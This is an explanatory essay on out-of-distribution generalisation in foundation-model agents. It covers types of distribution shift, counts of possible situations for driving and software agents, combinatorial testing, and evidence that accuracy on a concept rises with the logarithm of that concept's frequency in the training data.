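# How far foundation-model agents generalise beyond their training data in open environments

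## What it means for a situation to lie outside the training data

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers first pretrain on a broad mixture of data, usually text and images from the web, and then adapt to many particular tasks. Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining, using examples or rewards for the work the model is meant to do. People first used these models mainly to answer questions and produce text. Developers now also use them to build agents, which pursue a goal by repeatedly acting and observing the results. These agents browse the web, write software, control robots and drive cars.

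*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu et al., 2026) describes an agent's position at step $t$ by a history $h_t$, which contains the user's request and then each action so far with the observation that followed it. The agent's policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the rule for choosing the next action, $a_t$, from this history.

A driverless car may come upon a closed lane where cones taper across its path, an arrow board points left, and a worker may be waving traffic onto the shoulder. Most human drivers know what to do, even though closures differ in where the cones stand, whether the wind has knocked some over, and what the worker's gesture means. Driverless cars sometimes get this wrong. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo robotaxis entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

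A software agent can face situations outside its training data when its tools change. Suppose an agent looks up figures by calling tools, small programs maintained by other people, who may retire a tool, rename its fields, or keep its name and change what it calculates. In one test by Lv and colleagues, a tool that had multiplied a value by 0.5 during training multiplied it by 0.1 afterwards, with the new rule written in its description.

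Roads and other people's software are open environments because nobody designing a system for them can list or bound the situations it may meet. *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) contrasts such settings with the closed ones that conventional machine learning assumes, where the categories, measured features, data source and objective all stay fixed. Zhou's example is a forest-disease monitor trained on a summer's sensor readings. The season then changes, some batteries run out, and an insect new to the region brings a disease for which the monitor has no label. Creating examples of such changes beforehand helps only if somebody knows roughly which changes to expect.

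### Training and deployment distributions

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ the correct output. For an agent, $x$ is the history so far and $y$ is an acceptable next action. Training data come from a distribution $P(x, y)$, and the cases the system receives in use come from $Q(x, y)$. Distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$.

Without some assumption about how $Q$ relates to $P$, no method can learn to cope with the difference. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with pictures of cats and dogs. If the pictures stay the same but every "cat" label becomes "dog" and every "dog" label becomes "cat", nothing in the unlabelled pictures distinguishes the new situation from the old one. Researchers therefore study more restricted kinds of change.

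In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not: $Q(x) \neq P(x)$ but $Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$. The textbook describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and diet, but it would be of little use with real patients. A car trained on footage of traffic cones only in sunshine has a similar problem when it encounters them in snow, where they still mark a closed lane.

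*Label shift* is a change in how often each answer is correct, $Q(y) \neq P(y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same, $Q(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y)$. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but its symptoms stay the same. Similarly, during a summer of road works, "leave the lane" is the right driving action far more often, but the closures look like last year's.

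*Concept shift* changes the correct answer for the same input, so that $Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)$ even if $Q(x) = P(x)$. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting newspaper articles into local and world news, where the right label depends on the newspaper's location. The altered tool seems to be another example, since the same call now returns a different number. But if $x$ includes the tool's description, which the agent can read, then the input has changed and the rule "follow the description" still works. The type of shift therefore depends on what one counts as input. This matters in practice because agents can read about a rule change that is documented, but not one that is unannounced.

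The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by $\beta(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$, so that examples typical of deployment count for more. Developers can estimate this ratio by training a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. This works only if the support of $P$, the set of inputs with non-zero probability under $P$, contains every input the system will meet. For an input outside the support, the weight is infinite and there is no training example to apply it to.

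An agent's actions also affect what it observes next. Lv and colleagues point out that a disturbance at one step enters the history and affects every later decision, whereas an image classifier processes each unusual image separately. Deploying a model can itself change $Q$. In the textbook's example, a lender notices that people in Oxford shoes tend to repay and starts lending on that basis. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords, though they are no more creditworthy than before.

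### Rare, novel and adversarial inputs

The term "edge case" covers several different conditions. If a fleet's recordings contain three clips of an overturned lorry blocking a lane, that situation is rare. A lane blocked by a collapsed hot-air balloon is novel if no clip shows one. It is not necessarily out of distribution in the strict sense, because the same fleet on the same roads might have filmed one in another year. The event would then have a small probability under $P$, and the sample happened to miss it.

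A policy that has learned only from American roads would hardly ever encounter left-hand traffic, even with more American driving data. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) uses the move from the United States to the United Kingdom as an example of a transfer that people regularly manage but that seems exceedingly ambitious for a learned driving policy. The paper also draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where one can attach probabilities to the outcomes, and uncertainty, where one cannot. Overturned lorries are a risk in this sense, whereas a type of vehicle that nobody has yet thought of is a case of uncertainty.

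An adversarial input is one that somebody has found by searching for an error. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) shows a picture of a chihuahua that an image classifier confidently labels a microwave after a change too small for a person to notice. The altered picture's pixels are almost identical to those of an ordinary one, so simple distance from the training data does not explain the mistake. Models also make errors on inputs of the kind they trained on, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, treats detecting those errors and detecting unfamiliar data as separate tasks. If a self-driving car enters a closed lane, the mistake alone does not show that the closure was unfamiliar to it.

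Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary either. According to *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), "anomaly", "novelty", "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" are synonyms in part of the literature and have separate meanings elsewhere. For a horse detector, for example, a zebra would be an anomaly and a new breed of horse would be a novelty.

### Why the boundary is hard to draw

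The most natural picture of "outside the data" is geometric. If $d$ numbers describe each input, a dataset is a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. Its convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains the cloud. In two dimensions, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Predicting inside the hull is called interpolation and predicting outside it extrapolation. A common belief was that neural networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly.

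Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this picture does not hold for the data that networks actually handle. If $N$ random points are spread uniformly through a $d$-dimensional ball and one more is added, the probability that the new point falls inside the convex hull of the others tends to zero as $d$ grows, unless $N$ grows exponentially too. Fewer than $2^{d/2}/d$ points are not enough. At 100 dimensions that is about eleven trillion points, and a 32-by-32 colour thumbnail has 3,072 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that the volume of a high-dimensional body concentrates near its surface. A new sample therefore lies beyond the earlier ones in some direction, even when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical.

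Real images behave in much the same way, even after a network has processed them. Balestriero and colleagues used a pretrained network that represents each photograph in ImageNet, a standard collection, as 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30. Networks still classify test photographs well, so lying outside the hull is not a sign that a network will fail.

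Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that Balestriero and colleagues had looked for the hull in the wrong space. In small image classifiers, the activity of the last hidden layer's 128 units could be compressed to eight numbers, or even four, while preserving accuracy. Most test images lay inside the hull in this compressed space, but nearness to training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. Whether to call this interpolation remains disputed, but either way, falling outside the hull is a poor warning sign of error. Distance from familiar cases in the network's own representation looks more promising, though the evidence here comes from networks that classify handwritten digits and thumbnails, which are very different from an agent built on a web-scale model.

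Outsiders often do not know what $P$ is for a foundation model. Many developers do not disclose their pretraining data, and *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the collections are so large that it is difficult to say what a language model has not seen. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) had to use a toy case to be sure that its test inputs were unfamiliar. It trained a character-level model on simple stories written by GPT-4, which were expected to contain no typing errors, and then added typing errors to the test stories.

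*Contextures* (2025) argues instead that pretraining sets are so large that test samples will very seldom be missing from them, so it is enough to study subpopulation shift, in which the same kinds of case appear in different proportions. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes this shift as a change from $\sum_i \alpha_i P_i$ to $\sum_i \beta_i P_i$, where each $P_i$ is the distribution of one group of cases and only the weights change. The assumption that test samples are seldom missing is plausible for single sentences or pictures, but much less so for an agent, whose input is a long history of particular actions and replies. Even where it holds, a group that is very rare in pretraining (tiny $\alpha_i$) may be common at test time (large $\beta_i$). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its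 pretraining data, yet fail when the goals, the form of the interaction or some hidden assumption changes.

Training in stages blurs the boundary further, since each stage has its own data. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of out-of-distribution inputs on these stages. Let $D^{(k)}$ be the distribution of the data at stage $k$, which may be pretraining, fine-tuning on worked examples, or later training on human preferences. An input $x$ is out of distribution for stage $k$ if it is unlikely under $D^{(k)}$ in some specified sense, for instance if its probability falls below a threshold $\tau_k$. It is out of distribution for the foundation model if this is true of any stage that matters to the task.

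The same input can therefore fall within the training data of one stage but outside that of another. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be typical of the pretraining data but not of the fine-tuning data. The model then has the knowledge but fails to follow the instruction, which calls for a different fix than missing knowledge would. Similarly, a car's model might have been trained on thousands of web photographs of arrow boards but no demonstrations of a driver obeying one.

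For agents, this is a better definition than one that compares a single $P$ with a single $Q$, but it is hard to apply. Someone has to choose the thresholds and decide which stages matter. The pretraining data for proprietary models are often at best partly observable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Raw probability is also misleading for long inputs, because any particular ten-page transcript is extremely improbable, however ordinary its contents.

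### The argument from coverage

Many researchers doubt that pretraining on ever more data will make agents dependable in settings like these. Their full argument has four premises.

1. An agent in an open environment can meet far more situations than any dataset contains.
2. Web-scale data cover common situations densely and rare ones thinly or not at all.
3. Where the data are thin, the agent often acts wrongly.
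4. Its operators cannot find or catch all such failures before they do harm.

The conclusion is that pretraining alone does not make an agent reliable in open settings.

This form combines ideas from several authors, none of whom states it in exactly these terms. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* comes closest. It argues that internet-scale pretraining has brought many previously unseen scenarios into the training distribution, but that covering them all would take an exponentially large number of cases. Its example is a child who runs into the street in a snowstorm while a driverless car is dealing with a broken traffic light.

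Premise 1 predates the current models. *Deep Nets* (2018) argued for it in computer vision, where datasets would have to become exponentially large to match the combinations found in real images. It limited the claim to open settings and exempted medical imaging, where context varies little (the pancreas is always close to the duodenum). For premise 2, Lehman and colleagues note that a network can accept any image or text as input, while its training data come from a "sliver" of the possible inputs. They grant that collecting more data improves coverage of unlikely situations.

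The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes even very large models as bounded by their training data and prone to overconfident errors on rare cases. Lehman and colleagues give a reason to expect such errors: no theory guarantees sensible output far from the training data, and the right action in an unfamiliar situation may not be a blend of the right actions in familiar ones. For example, a person who finds an unknown mushroom that shares features with several edible species should still not eat it.

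On premise 4, the same paper expresses doubt that anyone can foresee every failure of a learning algorithm in an open world. Wang and colleagues add that generative models often fail silently, giving a fluent wrong answer instead of refusing. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on driverless cars, calls edge cases a problem that is "never going away", and a commentary in Communications of the ACM applies the same concern to every mission-critical use of machine learning.

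A large number of new situations would not by itself establish the conclusion, because a model that had learned the parts of situations and how they combine could in principle handle endless new combinations. Someone who knows the colour pink and knows elephants can likewise recognise a pink elephant at first sight. According to Premise 3, models do not do this often enough. This is the argument's main empirical claim, and "often" is vague. Premise 4 is also necessary, because Lehman and colleagues count an agent as robust if it succeeds in an unforeseeable situation or at least fails gracefully. A car would therefore pass their test if it could detect every lane closure it was unable to navigate and pull over safely.

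The word "alone" also limits the conclusion, because fine-tuning, tools, a human on call or a restricted operating area could supply what pretraining does not. Wang and colleagues argue that there is a limit to what a model's parameters can cover, and conclude that developers should build more agents, with tools and checks around the model. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) sets out a far stronger position, that the world changes too unexpectedly for statistical reasoning to be a suitable core for an AI system. Lehman and colleagues do not go nearly that far. They accept that very broad data and large networks capture a great range of useful behaviour, and that an agent may need nothing more in many ordinary situations.

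## How many different situations an agent can meet

Premise 1 is that an agent in an open environment can meet far more situations than any dataset contains. Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu supported it in *Deep Nets* with a calculation about a graphics program that draws a single object. The program has 13 parameters, which set the camera's position, the lighting, the object's texture and so on. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the number of different images is

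$$1{,}000^{13} = (10^3)^{13} = 10^{39}.$$

By one estimate, this set of images is about $10^{30}$ times the size of any dataset that existed at the time. A dataset a million times larger would still contain only one in every $10^{24}$ of the images. Real scenes also have many objects, which can partly hide one another in a great many ways.

Every extra parameter multiplies the total by 1,000, so Yuille and Liu expect the data needed to grow exponentially. Medical images are an exception because few of their parameters vary much.

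With five values per parameter instead of 1,000, the total falls to $5^{13}$, or about 1.2 billion, which is roughly the size of the datasets Yuille and Liu had in mind. The argument's strength therefore depends on how fine a system's distinctions need to be, as well as on the number of parameters.

### Counting histories

The number of possible inputs grows faster for agents, because an agent's input is a history. If there are $b$ possible observations at each step, there are $b^T$ possible sequences of observations after $T$ steps. If the agent can also choose among $a$ actions at each step, there are $(ab)^T$ possible histories. A software agent that makes 50 tool calls, each with ten possible kinds of reply, could receive any of $10^{50}$ sequences of replies.

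Ten factors might describe the scene when the driverless car from the earlier example approaches a lane closure: the type of road, the weather, the light, the road surface, the density of traffic, which lane is closed, what marks the closure, what the signs show, who is directing traffic, and who else is close by. Each factor might have five values. For example, traffic might be directed by nobody, a worker waving cars on, a worker holding a stop sign, a police officer, or a passer-by. There would then be $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ different closures. A fleet that filmed a new one every minute, day and night, would need more than 18 years to film them all.

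If the car takes 30 seconds to get past, and any of five things can happen in each second, each opening scene can develop in $5^{30}$ ways. The $5^{10}$ opening scenes can therefore lead to $5^{40}$ histories, or about $9 \times 10^{27}$.

These totals depend heavily on how a situation is described. If we count raw pixel values instead, an hour of video from a single low-resolution colour camera (640 by 480 pixels, 30 frames a second) could take about $10^{240{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ forms. Almost all of them would be static that no car's camera will ever record.

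### What a large count proves

In 1989, AI planning researchers argued over proposals to work out in advance what an agent should do in every situation and store the answers. Ginsberg criticised these proposals in *Universal Planning*. An agent with $n$ on/off sensors can receive $2^n$ combinations of readings, so a table of responses needs $2^n$ rows.

Ginsberg showed that a compact electronic circuit usually cannot replace the table. If the agent has $a$ on/off outputs, there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ possible tables. A circuit of $g$ logic gates can be wired in at most $16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$ ways. Unless $g$ grows exponentially with $n$, there are far fewer circuits than tables, so most tables have no small circuit. This holds even if the agent decides only whether to act ($a = 1$).

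*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989), a reply in the same issue, argues that the proof is about arbitrary functions, in which the right response to one set of readings gives no clue to the right response to any other. The same reasoning would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities that a program can exploit.

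Ginsberg's example of a hard task was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than $9! = 362{,}880$ arrangements. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack it is shown. It is controlled by a circuit of 152 gates and acts correctly in all $45!$ (about $10^{56}$) arrangements of 45 blocks. Blockhead looks for a block with the right letter, moves anything on top of it to the table, and puts the block in place. It keeps no record of which blocks it moved out of the way, so it treats a vast number of arrangements as the same situation.

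A tiny rule can thus handle an enormous number of situations. But Chapman designed this rule by hand, and Blockhead read the blocks' letters and positions directly from the simulation instead of working them out from pixels. The example proves that a compact policy can exist, but not that a model would learn one from data. Chapman also conceded that Pengi, a more ambitious program with the same design, could not recognise some kinds of novel situation.

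### Separate and interacting factors

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how the factors combine. The table below gives invented safe speeds, in kilometres per hour, for three road surfaces and three levels of visibility.

| | Clear | Haze | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| **Wet** | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| **Icy** | 50 | 40 | 20 |

Surface and visibility affect the speed separately. Ice lowers it by 50 whatever the visibility, and fog lowers it by 30 whatever the surface. A learner that knows the effects are separate needs only the five entries in the top row and left-hand column to work out the other four, such as $100 - 50 - 30 = 20$ for fog on ice.

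With $k$ factors of $n$ values each, this method takes $k(n-1)+1$ cases: one starting case, and one more for each remaining value of each factor. For the lane closures, that is 41 cases instead of 9.8 million.

Now suppose that fog and ice together make it unsafe to drive at all. Experience of ice in clear weather, and of fog on dry roads, would still suggest a speed of 20. The two factors interact, and the learner has to see the combination or have some other way of knowing about it. If any set of up to $t$ factors may interact, the number of cases needed rises to

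$$\sum_{j=0}^{t} \binom{k}{j}(n-1)^j.$$

For ten factors with five values each, this gives:

| Largest number of factors that interact | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (all effects are separate) | 41 |
| 2 | 761 |
| 3 | 8,441 |
| 4 | 62,201 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |

These are minimums, because they assume well-chosen cases without errors and a learner that already knows which factors matter and how many can interact. A real learner has to discover much of this from the data.

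Some interactions, however, are easy to learn. How a car should respond to an arrow board depends on whether a worker is directing traffic, but one general rule, that the worker's gesture overrides the board, covers every combination of gesture and arrow. Interactions between chess pieces are much harder to learn because, as Ginsberg points out, moving one piece by one square can completely change the best move.

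Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, proved a similar result for tasks with several steps. If a task has $T$ steps and each step is one of $D$ operations, there are $D^T$ possible tasks. They showed that a learner can master all of them, with high probability, after training on about $D \ln(100DT)$ tasks drawn at random. For five operations and ten steps, that is 43 tasks out of 9.8 million. This small number is enough because the training data include the result of every step, so each task provides information about ten operations.

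The theorem assumes unlimited examples of each training task and some demonstrations of the new task. Abedsoltan and colleagues found that if somebody picks the training tasks adversarially, a model can train on nearly all the tasks and still fail on the rest. In their experiments, small models generalised to new logic tasks only when they wrote out the intermediate steps.

Other theorems concern the size of the network. *Position* (2025) considers functions that are "compositionally sparse", meaning that they are composed of simpler functions with only a few inputs each. To approximate such a function of $d$ inputs to within an error $\epsilon$, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-d}$ parameters. A deep network whose layout matches the function's structure needs only about $d\epsilon^{-2}$. With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constant factors,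 the shallow network needs ten billion parameters and the deep one needs 1,000.

It is less obvious that real problems have this structure. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) said it was unclear why they would, and conjectured that the wiring of the human cortex leads people to pose problems of this kind. *Position* goes further, stating that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, which would presumably include any useful driving policy. But these results show only that a network of reasonable size could represent the right policy, not how much training data it would take to find that policy.

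A network can also learn interactions that do not exist. Yuille and Liu describe a network that mistook a monkey holding a guitar for a human, and the guitar for a bird, presumably because its training pictures had shown guitars with people and birds in jungles. They also report that one detector's average precision at finding a sofa varied from 0.1 to 1.0 with the camera angle. These networks predate today's foundation models, but they show how a learner can make a task much harder than necessary by treating separate factors as if they interacted.

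### Covering arrays

Software testers have long faced the same problem. They cannot test every combination of a complex program's settings, so they often use a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values of any $t$ settings appears at least once.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and underline, that can each be on or off. There are 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests cover every possible setting of every group of three effects. The guide also describes a control panel with 34 switches, which has 17 billion possible settings. For this panel, 33 tests cover every setting of every group of three switches, and 85 tests do the same for groups of four. Each test sets all 34 switches, so it covers one setting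 of each of the 5,984 groups of three.

The number of tests grows in proportion to $n^t \log k$, so adding factors requires few extra tests, while raising $t$ by one multiplies the number by about $n$. For the lane closures, covering every combination of four factors would take at least $5^4 = 625$ tests, and perhaps two or three times as many with the usual inefficiencies. This is far below the 62,201 cases in the table above because a test only has to expose a failure, whereas a learner has to work out the right response to every combination.

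Covering arrays are useful mainly when most failures involve few factors. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. In the NASA system, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, and 98% involved at most three values. Of 109 medical-device recalls with enough detail to analyse, only three involved more than two conditions. No failure in any of these systems required more than six conditions.

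NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It reports that in several studies, tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found, but it adds that such tests are not guaranteed to find all defects.

Researchers have applied the method to driving. *ComOpT* (2021) used it to generate simulated scenarios for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and found cases in which the car hit pedestrians crossing the road or could not make simple right turns. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends covering arrays for testing neural networks that detect objects, but it also recommends random tests because a fault may involve more than $t$ factors.

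I would not assume that the interaction rule holds for agents built on foundation models.

The studies behind combinatorial testing examined conventional software, where a programmer may have written a faulty instruction that runs only if, say, the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. A neural network combines thousands of inputs at once, and its failures may not depend on a few factors that a tester would think to name. Kuhn and colleagues also warned in 2004 that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and an agent's history is such a sequence.

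A covering array also contains only the factors and values that somebody has listed. The Ariane 5 rocket failed because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, and the software could not convert the number. A single factor was enough to cause the failure, but a test would have caught it only if someone had included a velocity that high. Similarly, no list of ordinary obstacles will test a car's response to a collapsed hot-air balloon. Testers must also know the right response in every test, which the 2010 NIST guide treats as the most glaring difficulty.

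### Different situations, same action

Many situations call for the same action, so an agent needs to tell fewer of them apart. The NIST guide's example is a program that admits most employees to a system only between 9 am and 5 pm. A day has 1,440 minutes, but the program should treat 4:00 am and 7:03 am identically, so a tester can divide the day into three periods.

Likewise, nearly all of the 9.8 million lane closures call for the car to keep going, slow down, change lanes or stop. Choosing among these few actions can still be hard, since by Ginsberg's proof even a yes-or-no decision can depend on every sensor. It helps that many differences between closures rarely affect the right action, such as whether cones or barrels mark the closed lane. The hard cases are those where a small difference changes the right action, such as whether a worker is raising a hand to stop the car or to greet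 a colleague. According to Kuhn and colleagues, software errors also tend to occur at such boundaries between one correct action and another.

Yuille and Liu estimate that a person sees about $10^9$ images a year, at 30 a second. At that rate, it would take $10^{30}$ years to see every possible picture of the single object in their example. The images a person sees also vary little, because each is almost identical to the one before. Yet adults easily recognise familiar objects from new angles and in odd surroundings. Yuille and Liu attribute this to people's ability to perceive three-dimensional structure, learn from a few examples, and ignore unhelpful context.

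They doubted that deep networks in their existing form could do the same, and expected AI systems to need explicit representations of parts and of the rules for combining them. The figure of $10^{39}$ does not establish this claim, which is about how networks learn. Human success does not show that pretraining is enough either, because evolution has shaped people's brains and people can explore their surroundings as they learn.

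Premise 1 is therefore true, so an agent cannot memorise the right response to every situation or be tested in all of them. It could still generalise, but it would need some experience of each value of every factor, even when the factors have separate effects, and more experience where they interact. Whether pretraining supplies that experience depends on what the data contain.

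## What web-scale data cover and where they are thin

Premise 2 is that web-scale data cover common situations densely and rare ones thinly or not at all. Testing it means counting how often each concept appears in a dataset and checking whether models do worse on the rare ones. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues did this for 4,029 concepts, including goldfish, alleys and people brushing their teeth, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024).

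Much of their evidence concerns CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021 and many later systems use to process images. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training pulls the numbers for an image closer to those for its caption. To classify a photograph, a user supplies some possible labels, and the model picks the label whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the model has not trained on examples prepared for that test, although its pretraining data may have included thousands of pictures of the same thing.

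### Counting concepts in captioned images

Udandarao and colleagues examined five public datasets, ranging from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. They tested 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. They took the concepts they studied from 27 existing tests of such models.

"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" counted an image-caption pair towards a concept only if both the caption and the image matched it. For the captions, it reduced every word to its dictionary form and indexed the captions containing each word. A caption matched a concept of several words if it contained all of them. For the images, it used RAM++, a model that tags what a picture shows. Requiring both matches was sensible because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the image and its caption had no concept in common.

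In every dataset, a few concepts were very common, while more than two thirds were very rare for the dataset's size. The datasets had different sources and filters but tended to lack the same concepts, with correlations between their concept counts ranging from 0.63 to 0.97. Another crawl of the web would therefore mostly add more examples of concepts that are already common.

### What a tenfold increase buys

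Average accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line as the concept's frequency rose exponentially. If $A(f)$ is the accuracy on a concept that appears $f$ times, and $b$ is the gain for each tenfold increase, then

$$A(f) = A(100) + b \log_{10}(f/100).$$

The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of four CLIP models with the same design (ViT-B/16) but different training data. The columns group concepts by how many matching pairs Udandarao and colleagues found for each.

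| Training pairs | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 4 | 12 | 17 | 27 | 39 |
| 12 million | 16 | 26 | 32 | 46 | 57 |
| 15 million | 21 | 25 | 30 | 39 | 46 |
| 400 million | 52 | 52 | 57 | 61 | 71 |

In the 12-million row, each tenfold increase in a concept's examples adds about 10 percentage points to accuracy. Suppose a concept appears 100 times in that dataset and the model recognises it 40% of the time. Accuracy would rise to 50% with 1,000 examples and 60% with 10,000. Reaching 90% would take 10 million examples, 100,000 times the original number. To get that many by collecting more web data of the same kind, developers would need 1.2 trillion pairs instead of 12 million.

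This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the line must flatten at or before 100% accuracy. The line also compares different concepts within a dataset, and rare concepts may be harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity.

Models may score higher on common concepts partly because the training data are more likely to contain near-copies of the test images for those concepts. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a dataset of 200 million image-text pairs, removed the 50 million images most similar to a standard ImageNet test set, and trained a new CLIP model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency in the training data. The same trend appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated images with a mix of concepts deliberately different from the web's.

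The evidence is weaker for image generators. Existing human ratings of their pictures showed no consistent trend, so Udandarao and colleagues ran a small study in which six volunteers judged generated portraits of 360 public figures. The likenesses were better for people whose names appeared more often in the training captions.

Plentiful data on related concepts can partly make up for having few examples of a concept itself. In the table, accuracy for concepts with 100 to 1,000 matching pairs was 27% after training on 3 million pairs and 61% after training on 400 million. The number of examples of each concept was about the same, so the improvement probably came from the rest of the larger dataset. Pictures of other birds, for instance, may teach a model which markings to look at when it meets a species it has rarely seen.

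Udandarao and colleagues treat the low scores in the zero column as further support for their conclusion. The results for the smaller datasets fit this reading, but the model trained on 400 million pairs scored 52% on concepts with a count of zero, the same as on concepts with a count of 1 to 10. The count may have missed some examples, because the researchers set RAM++ to avoid false matches even if that meant overlooking true ones. Even a low miss rate would leave many real examples uncounted among 400 million pairs. The model may also have generalised from related concepts. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a count of zero is weak evidence that a concept is new to the model.

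### Testing the rarest concepts

Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the least frequent concepts, including eggnog, the letter opener, the wormsnake and the Airbus A310. Half of the concepts had fewer than 98 matching pairs in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs. The test's 130,000 images come only from search results dated after January 2023, to reduce overlap with the training data, and the researchers checked the labels by hand.

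All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet, by 12 to 37 percentage points. The table shows five of them. Its last column gives the error rate on Let It Wag! divided by the error rate on ImageNet.

| Training data | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Let It Wag! accuracy | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 151 million | 60.2% | 32.9% | 1.7 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 151 million | 65.6% | 40.5% | 1.7 |
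| LAION-2B | 151 million | 66.6% | 41.8% | 1.7 |
| LAION-2B | 2.5 billion | 80.1% | 63.5% | 1.8 |
| DataComp-DFN | 986 million | 83.4% | 71.9% | 1.7 |

Rarity does not explain all of the gap. Many of the 290 concepts are bird species or aircraft types that look much alike, and a model might confuse them even after training on many examples of each.

Larger models and better data clearly helped with rare concepts. The best model in the table recognised 72% of the images, more than twice the weakest model's share. Udandarao and colleagues observe that the more capable models seem to be closing the gap, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio of error rates barely changed, which suggests that these models improved on everything and that rare concepts stayed about 1.7 times as error-prone.

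MetaCLIP-400M has about as many pairs as LAION-400M, but its developers evened out the frequencies of concepts. At the same model size, scores were 7.6 points higher than with LAION-400M on Let It Wag! and 5.4 points higher on ImageNet. As a share of the remaining errors, though, the improvement was slightly larger on ImageNet, so these results are not clear evidence that balancing especially helps rare concepts.

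Rebalancing is also limited to repeating or favouring existing examples. Where the web has too few, Udandarao and colleagues suggest using synthetic images, much as developers of driverless cars simulate rare events. In models trained on 30 million generated images, accuracy on a concept still depended on how often it appeared in the training data, so developers would presumably have to generate many examples of each rare concept.

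Web data can cover a concept well in images but thinly in captions. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) tested two CLIP models on groups of concepts such as weather, texture and camera angle. The models generally scored higher on the groups that captions in LAION-400M mentioned more often. Nearly every photograph shows some texture, but captions seldom mention it, so a model that learns from them has few examples of how to name it. How often concepts appear together also affects accuracy. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found lower accuracy on common concepts in unusual pairings.

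### Facts in language models

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took two large collections of factual questions and counted the pretraining documents relevant to each question. They treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the question's main subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born.

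BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000, again a gain of roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. The count of relevant documents was crude, though. In a sample of 300 that the researchers read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

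Documents that mentioned only the subject or only the answer did not make up for a lack of documents that mentioned both. When the subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents about either one did not predict accuracy. A model trained on many documents about Dante could therefore still fail to answer a question about him if few of them contained the answer.

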